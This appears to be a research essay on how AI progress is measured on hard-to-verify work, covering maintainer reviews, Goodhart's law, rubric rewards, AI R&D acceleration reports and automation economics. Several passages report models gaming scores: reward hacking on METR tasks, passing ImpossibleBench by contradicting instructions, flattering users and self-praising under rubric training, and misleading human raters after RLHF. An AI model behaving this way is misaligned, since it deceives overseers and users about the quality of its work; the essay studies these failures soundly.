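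The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that a maintainer could not accept any of it as it stood. The main functions often worked, but the agent had added too few tests of its own, explained too little or ignored the project's conventions. The reviewers estimated that repairing code that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a whole task, so the agent might still have saved time.

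That agent is now outdated, and the study was small. METR followed it up in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pieces of code written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human contributions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing. For example, if maintainers approve 34% of a model's work, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

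After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the automatic tests. Their approval rate was about 24 points below the automatic score. This gap probably overstates the difference in ability, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. But the gap does measure how much the automatic tests leave out. The tests checked whether the code fixed the fault, and the maintainers also cared whether they could maintain it for years.

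### Goodhart's law

The gap between a score and what people want tends to grow when somebody tries hard to raise the score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a delivery firm pays its drivers for each parcel they mark as delivered by five o'clock, some drivers will mark parcels they haven't delivered yet.

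Part of the effect occurs even without dishonesty. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a report and an imperfect judge picks the one it rates highest. Each version's rating is its real quality plus an error, and both have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner's rating will be about 3.5 points above the mean, but half of that is error, so its real quality will be only about 1.8 points above. The truly best version would be about 2.5 points above. The judge's pick is still better than the average version, but by less than its rating suggests.

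With stronger selection, real quality can fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then had a language model write *n* answers to each question, picked the answer that a small judge liked best, and scored it with the large model. The average gain in real quality followed this formula:

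gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* and *β* depend on the judge, and *d* measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gain rises until *d* equals *α*/(2*β*), then declines. For a hypothetical judge with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gain is greatest when picking from about 150 answers. Picking from 24 million would leave the quality no better than with a single answer, because the selected answer would be the one that benefited most from the judge's mistakes. The gain also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning against the small judges. Larger judges allowed greater gains, so a better score delays the decline.

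Researchers have measured how often models satisfy a written score without doing the job. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had done so in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a larger set of software tasks. In the first set the model could usually see how the scoring worked, which probably explains much of the difference. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, contains programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. These tasks don't represent everyday work, and the figure doesn't measure how often models cheat when they could pass honestly.

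Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. All such rates include only the cheating that researchers caught, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect them.

People cause some of these failures by writing bad specifications. METR (2026) had designed its software tasks to be well-specified, but when it revised them in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 and rewrote the definitions of another 40, almost a third in total. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and loopholes that agents could exploit.

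### Turning judgement into a reward

If experts can break their opinion into a list of small questions, called a rubric, developers can train models on the answers. For *HealthBench* (2025), Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, about ten for each. One criterion might be that the reply tells the patient to call an ambulance, and another that it avoids jargon. A second AI model checks which criteria each reply meets.

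Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used such lists as rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Each criterion has a weight *w*, and the judge gives it a mark *c* of 1 or 0:

reward = sum of *w* × *c* / sum of *w*

If the ambulance is worth 5 points, a question about the patient's medicines 3 and plain language 2, a reply that omits only the question earns 7/10. The model then learns from groups of replies, much as DeepSeek's did from mathematics problems. Partial marks help because some imperfect replies in a group are usually better than others. Training with rubrics improved results on HealthBench by up to 31% compared with training in which the judge gave each reply a single overall grade.

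Zenan Huang and colleagues tried the method on writing and conversation in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a medium-sized model on about 5,000 examples. Its average score on open-ended tests rose by 5.2 points, slightly above the score of a model more than 20 times as large, and its prose became less mechanical. This is some evidence against Mastroianni's argument that developers can't train what nobody can quantify, because the researchers improved the model's prose using many partial descriptions of good writing, without a single number for it.

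But the model also learned to flatter the user at the start of a reply and to praise its own answer, because the judge scored such replies higher. The researchers had to write another rubric to discourage this. A rubric is a specification, and specifications often fail by omitting something that seemed too obvious to state. The test scores also came partly from AI judges, which may share the training judge's weaknesses. Scores from readers who had never seen the rubrics would be a better test.

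The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA uses a harsher kind of rubric. A model has to find facts in several documents and produce work that meets every requirement in a detailed brief. IBTimes UK reports that on the benchmark's main measure, one material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero, so a model can't make up for a serious mistake with many small merits. This works because lawyers largely agree on which mistakes are unforgivable, and it would be harder to apply to a short story.

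### Whether skills rise together

These experiments bear on a disagreement about how far progress on tasks that are easy to check carries over to tasks that are hard to check. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that hard-to-check skills follow a lower curve than easy-to-check ones. Anthropic thinks that the skills it measures rise together. If so, a good score in one field would be a reason to expect a good score in another.

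There is solid evidence that language models' scores on different tests rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared many models on a range of standard tests and found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation. A model that was good at general knowledge was usually also good at common-sense questions and programming. But all those tests had answer keys, so the result can't show whether a skill that nobody has scored would rise at the same rate, which is the point in dispute.

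Maggie Huan and colleagues tested transfer more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained copies of one model only on mathematics. The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their abilities in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. Training on checkable problems can therefore improve performance in other subjects, depending on the training method. However, those subjects also had scores, and none was as loosely defined as choosing a research project.

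Epoch AI's study of its own work supports Ord. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded them on real tasks. OpenAI found the reverse in law, where Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on tasks with a detailed brief and a list of requirements. Different subjects and graders may explain part of the difference, and OpenAI was reporting on its own product. But the reversal also fits Mowshowitz's complaint that Astra is better at satisfying graders than at helping users.

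Naam tried to measure the gap between the curves using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam estimated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. If both curves doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

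The two sets of tasks differ in more than how easy their results are to check. Employees' requests depend on private code and earlier conversations, and employees choose what to delegate, so Naam's gap probably has several causes. Epoch AI was more cautious about the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

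The evidence is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of either view. Models' judgement has improved, as results on METR's evaluation-design task and GDPval show, but models with equal benchmark scores can differ widely in the quality of their unscored work. A firm that has seen only the benchmark scores should expect a newer model to be better at the firm's loosely defined jobs, but should still test it on those jobs before relying on it.

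### What expert ratings measure

Blind comparison is the best way to use expert opinion. It removes prejudice for or against machines and requires no theory of what makes one report better than another, but it does require several judges. In GDPval, two experts who compared the same pair of documents agreed only about 71% of the time. The maintainers who rejected a third of the human code that their projects had accepted were no more consistent. Averages over hundreds of comparisons can be reliable, but one expert's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence.

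Ratings can also improve when the work does not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make answers correct more often, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Longer inspection would catch some of these errors but would make large tests expensive.

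An expert's rating of a plan is a forecast and can be wrong. According to The Decoder, the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the ideas AI agents had proposed, though many were unoriginal. But the real gains were small, and the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise.

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto checked such forecasts on a larger scale. In 2024 they had specialists in language technology rate research ideas without knowing their origin. The specialists rated an AI model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, with scores of 5.6 and 4.8 on a ten-point scale. The researchers then recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas, each of which took more than 100 hours, and had other specialists review the finished projects. Ratings of the AI's ideas fell much further than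 those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The reviewers could see weaknesses in the experiments that were not visible in the proposals. The AI model dates from 2024, so the ranking may have changed, but the study is still a strong reason to distrust ratings of untested proposals, whoever wrote them.

Some work can't be fully judged even when the product is finished. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects towns were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick defined success exactly, and an experienced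 publisher could give an opinion of the newsletter today, but it will take up to a year to find out whether enough sellers will pay for it.

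## Records from AI companies and software teams

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so their records show machines contributing to design in everyday work. Researchers delegate tasks because they want them done, whether or not the results can be scored, so the records cover much of what benchmarks leave out. But the companies choose what to publish, and they sell the models they report on.

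### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) in September and an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

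For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether tasks had succeeded and counted only those whose outcome could be established. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, without timing anyone. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for November.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 40/70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The uncertain tasks are probably often the ones that are hard to check, so the published rates may overstate or understate how well agents do the work that critics of automation care about.

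OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 5% to 43% of the tasks researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, even though the agents have not improved. But OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks. If the tasks within each length group became harder, the rates understate how much the agents improved.

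Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

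This order doesn't fit Wei's rule, since programs can test code more easily than explanations. One possible reason is that serving code has to run fast on many machines at once, which is expensive to test. The judging agent may also have missed more failures in the explanations, because a wrong explanation is harder to spot than a crash. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

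By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices and running them for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. These figures measure how much the agents work, which can increase even if they achieve no more. A survey of 101 staff comes closer to measuring the agents' value. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. That estimate relies on guesses about a hypothetical trade, but it is much lower than some other figures AI researchers have reported for themselves.

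### Who supplied the ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its two latest models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers, who work on the stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with every idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

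These answers come from memory, and it is hard to divide credit between researcher and model. A researcher who asks a model for ten suggestions and develops one may honestly remember the result as their own. The difference between the two models also depends on a few people in one department, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

OpenAI's records show that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens (fragments of words) that agents wrote in September. But this fraction would be small even if agents were making many of the decisions, because planning takes few words. The decision to abandon a project may fit in one sentence, while the code for it runs to thousands of lines. The staff's opinions are better evidence that agents were not making many of the decisions. According to ixbt.com, staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging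 the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining specialist agreed but was not at all confident that this would stay true for long.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI assessed itself, whereas Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interview about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

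The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, without the newest of its internal models, was about 1.7.

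Such a ratio depends on how one draws the line through the scores. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, so that progress looks 1.9 times as fast. If 5 of the 19 points came from a single unusually large training run, the underlying rise was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Toby Ord made this kind of objection. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and when Ord allowed for this, he also got about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that Anthropic had redacted METR's main reason for its conclusion, and that the scores were only the main reason left. This reply is fair to METR, but readers can't see the redacted evidence to judge it for themselves.

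Anthropic's speedup looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, so Anthropic may have been partly catching up. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this explanation with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced by it.

METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be only 1.2 times as fast without that use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The acceleration began in October 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. This timing is limited evidence that AI was the cause, because METR thought other causes had probably played a large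 part in late 2025.

Most of the help came from researchers using AI as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's own figures suggest slightly more automation. According to Rodriguez, the share of the company's research that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none early in the year to about a quarter by August, though people still supervised it.

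Good's argument depends on machines that can design better machines, but this evidence suggests that in 2026 groups of people still design them with the help of machines. The acceleration supports part of his argument, because each model seems to make its successor arrive sooner. However, the acceleration is measured on benchmarks, and METR warned that the index might exaggerate the gain by concentrating on tasks that are easy to verify. The index might also understate the gain, since Anthropic's mathematics scores had not risen much faster even while AI systems were solving famous open problems.

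### How much faster people think they work

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster worker does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

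Still, the figures of 12 and 2 could both be right. If AI makes 55% of the original work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, all the work together takes half as long. Yudkowsky's guess about much faster AI researchers would require an unchanged share of just under 2%. The polls and the index together fit a much larger share, though the comparison is rough because benchmark scores do not rise in proportion to work done.

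The polls may also be wrong. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did real tasks from their own projects, some with AI tools and some without. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, they expected the tools to save them 24% of their time. The tasks took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards the programmers still believed they had saved 20%. Today's agents are far better than those tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the present. But the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to distrust any figure that depends on people estimating how long a job would have taken without AI. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey partly for this reason, and also for its small sample and its framing.

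Counting code avoids relying on people's memory, but more code does not always mean more useful work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic models this increase implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful as before and that code has not become wordier. If a program takes 300 lines to do what once took 100, it counts as a threefold gain. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

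### Google DeepMind and the role of spending

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup of its AI research as a whole (ixbt.com, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, 2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to work on about 88% of changes. The share of changes that agents handled entirely had grown from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

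Google based its conclusion on a survey of 12 senior staff and an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since the start of April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new rate is 1.3 times the old one, at the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Half a year of scores from a few models is too little data to distinguish a real 30% gain from chance, so the finding is compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one. Google attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more investment and computing power.

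The company's leaders have been less cautious. In the same month its co-founder Sergey Brin claimed that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In late November The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Things may have changed in six weeks, since Google released several models in that time. But an interview is a much weaker source than even an inconclusive report with an index.

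OpenAI's numbers are closer to Google's than to Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% more than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two measures differ somewhat.

By Naam's account, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but they left open how much came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running agents. Spending on agents counts as both an input and a use of AI.

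If progress speeds up because companies spend more, it should slow when they stop raising their budgets. If it speeds up because better models make research more productive for the same money, it could keep accelerating on a fixed budget, as Good expected. Telling these explanations apart would require records of what each company spent on every input and what it got in return. None of the three has published such records.

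### Who controls the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

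METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and faster progress attracts investors. But the company had also promised to strengthen its safety measures before its AI doubled the pace of research, so admitting to a speedup could also be against its interests. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private data, which makes the statement true but not very informative. METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that the acceleration has passed a factor of 2.

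Outside reviews may not settle such questions soon. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers directly track the automation of AI research and its effects on progress and oversight, because benchmarks may not reflect either.

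### Time horizons at work

Naam compared METR's extrapolated time horizons with figures of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. METR's were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours at 80% success. Naam extrapolated using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index.

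Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to make the comparison fairer. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes break. People might have failed at those tasks too, and METR tries to keep such tasks out of its tests. Naam found that the correction did not change the overall conclusion, though its size is uncertain.

The two scales use different people, which partly answers Naam. METR's times come from generally skilled professionals, and METR estimated that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates refer to their own expert researchers, a tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to factors of between three and four. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would close gaps of that size in about half a year. Naam knew of METR's estimate but thought the gaps were too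 large for it to explain.

The estimated horizon also depends heavily on the choice of 80% as the success rate. METR's formula, fitted to OpenAI's two October rates with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% success and about two and a quarter hours at 50%. The 16-minute figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since his includes the upward correction. The 50% figure is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that the best public models reached on METR's harder tasks, close to the tenfold difference that METR expected.

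The 80% horizon is so short because success at OpenAI fell only from 46% to 35% when tasks were twice as long. If length matters that little, something else must explain most of the failures. The range in success rates, from 79% for monitoring to 25% for serving code, suggests that it is the kind of task. Either company's average horizon is therefore a poor guide to any particular job. A manager with a two-hour task would learn more from the success rate for similar work.

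### Two large rewrites

Translating a program into another language is much better specified than most research. As in the MirrorCode benchmark, the old program serves as the specification, and an agent can run both versions and compare them. The compiler for Rust, a popular language for such rewrites, provides a second check by rejecting many common kinds of memory error.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude ported Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, more than any engineer could type. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

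GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), published by Engineer's Codex, this took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the directing, with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated the job would once have taken a team a year or two. At $200,000 a year each, a team of five would cost $1 million for one year.

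These are among the clearest cases of machines outperforming people on cost and speed in a large commercial project, though the human side of the comparison is again an estimate, because firms don't pay for the same rewrite twice, once with AI and once without. The likely savings are so large that machines would still come out ahead if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two or three, which isn't true of the smaller gains that OpenAI and Anthropic measured in research.

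Even a complete old program leaves some requirements unstated. It shows what the new version must do, but not whether its maintainers will be able to understand half a million lines they did not write. Comparing the two programs' outputs also tests only the inputs that somebody tries. Google has used Gemini agents on similar work, including more than 800,000 lines for Zircon, the core of its Fuchsia operating system. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that such rewrites go through automatic and manual audits and further testing before Google uses them. A count of days spent writing code may leave out the time this checking takes.

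## What past automation of work shows

The AI companies' records cover only a year or two and mostly one kind of work. Economists have data on the whole American workforce going back to 1960 and have used it to test whether machines take over the tasks that people can describe exactly.

### Routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, but driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were not, because nobody could write out the rules, as Polanyi had observed of many skills. The economists predicted that as computers became cheaper, firms would use them for routine tasks and people would do more of the nonroutine ones.

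"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) combined census and survey data on who held which jobs from 1960 to 1998 with a government dictionary that rated what each job required. From the 1970s, people did less routine work, both mental and manual, and more work that involved analysis or dealing with others. The change was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Those industries showed no such pattern in the 1960s, so an older trend is an unlikely explanation. Tasks also changed within single occupations. In the government's 1976 careers handbook, secretaries mainly typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers, but by 2000 many were training new staff and doing research on the internet.

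The dictionary had no rating for "routine", so the economists substituted the need to meet set limits and standards for routine mental work, and finger dexterity for routine manual work. Most of the results held when they tried broader combinations of ratings, but the result for routine mental work was significant only in the 1990s.

This is good evidence for von Neumann's promise when the questioner describes a procedure, but it provides little evidence about tasks where people can describe only the result, such as reading handwriting. In 1998, five years before the study appeared, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a system based on neural networks was reading several million cheques a day.

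### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that machine learning had made the routine rule obsolete. With enough data, they thought, machines could already do almost any task outside three bottlenecks:

- Perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room.
- Creative intelligence, which produces ideas that are both new and valuable.
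- Social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others.

Frey and Osborne thought that programs could easily produce new things, and that the main obstacle to automating creative work was specifying what people value clearly enough to put it in a program.

Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations according to whether all the tasks could be "sufficiently specified" for a machine, assuming plenty of data was available. An algorithm learned how these labels related to nine ratings of each job, such as originality and persuasion, and then estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of American jobs, which Frey and Osborne considered potentially automatable within perhaps a decade or two. The algorithm accurately predicted labels withheld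 from its training, but this shows only that the labels were consistent with the ratings. Frey and Osborne treated one of the nine ratings, finger dexterity, as a sign that a job was hard to automate, although Autor and colleagues had used it as a sign that work was routine.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared the predictions with changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. They found that the predictions explained nothing beyond what the older division into routine and non-routine jobs already explained. They also doubted some of the labels that Frey and Osborne's group had given to jobs. The group had marked accountants as fully automatable, although accountants interview staff and interpret a firm's results. It had also assumed that the data existed, which ignored the work of collecting it, a large part of many skilled jobs.

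The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* found that employment across 21 countries grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones from 2012 to 2019. Slower growth in high-risk occupations fits the prediction, but other changes, such as growing demand for health care, could explain part of the difference. By then, researchers using workers' own accounts of their tasks had also produced a much lower estimate of the risk, which the OECD gives as 14% of jobs at high risk on average across countries and 10% in the United States.

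Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as examples and found little sign that job losses in them had accelerated since 1999. One reason is that cheaper services can attract more customers. Another is that an occupation may include many different jobs. Some forecasts counted three million drivers as threatened by self-driving lorries, but only 1.7 million drove heavy lorries, and some of those delivered cement rather than driving long distances on motorways.

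Language models changed which occupations seemed most exposed to automation. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. After allowing for other measures, they found that occupations with higher Frey–Osborne scores for automation risk tended to be less exposed to language models. Frey and Osborne had put software engineers, journalists and architects in the low-risk group.

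Frey and Osborne reconsidered their predictions in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). Ten years earlier, they had written that a program could make subtle jokes if it had a rich enough store of knowledge and a way to score its attempts. They now thought both existed. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person, moving around unpredictable places, or radical originality, where nobody knows what to optimise for. They also wrongly suspected that language models were already close to their limits.

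### Criteria for machine learning

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, tried to describe suitable tasks directly. In a 2017 article in *Science*, they listed eight criteria:

- The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
- Large sets of digital examples exist, or people can create them.
- The goal and the measure of success are clear, and feedback is available.
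- The task needs no long chains of reasoning or broad common sense.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of each decision.
- Some errors are tolerable.
- What the system has to learn does not change quickly.
- The task needs no special dexterity or mobility.

The first and third criteria are close to the definitions of a well-specified and a checkable task. Several of the others describe the technology of 2017, and the one about reasoning is out of date because AI systems now prove famous conjectures.

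In 2018 Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Daniel Rock expanded the list to 23 factors and had online workers score 2,069 work activities. Average scores for whole occupations ranged only from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), so nearly every occupation seemed to mix suitable and unsuitable tasks.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, divides tasks into easy and hard. An easy task, such as boiling an egg, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. A hard task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough and treating it, depends on context and has no clear measure of success. Acemoglu expected AI to learn hard tasks mainly by copying people, which would keep it near the level of an average practitioner. Training with rubrics has since weakened that argument,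 because it lets a model improve on the examples it learned from. The division also made little difference to his forecast. He estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and allowing for hard tasks lowered that limit only to 0.53%.

### Whether checkability predicts AI use

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built an index of how easily developers could train AI on each of 17,951 work tasks by reinforcement learning. A language model gave zero to the 44% of tasks that require a body. It scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including how anyone would verify the result and whether a computer could simulate the setting. The index for each of these tasks is its average score, rescaled linearly from 1–10 to 0–100.

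Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index rates occupations by how easily AI can be trained on their tasks. Data-entry clerks, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored near the top, at about 75. Musicians and chief executives ranked much lower than on the older index by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates how useful AI is for tasks. Power-plant operators ranked higher, because their work involves little text but has results that instruments can measure. The two indexes had a correlation of 0.91 across all tasks but only 0.38 without the physical ones, so AI's usefulness for a task is fairly different from how easily it can be trained on it. The researchers have not yet tested their index against what firms actually automate.

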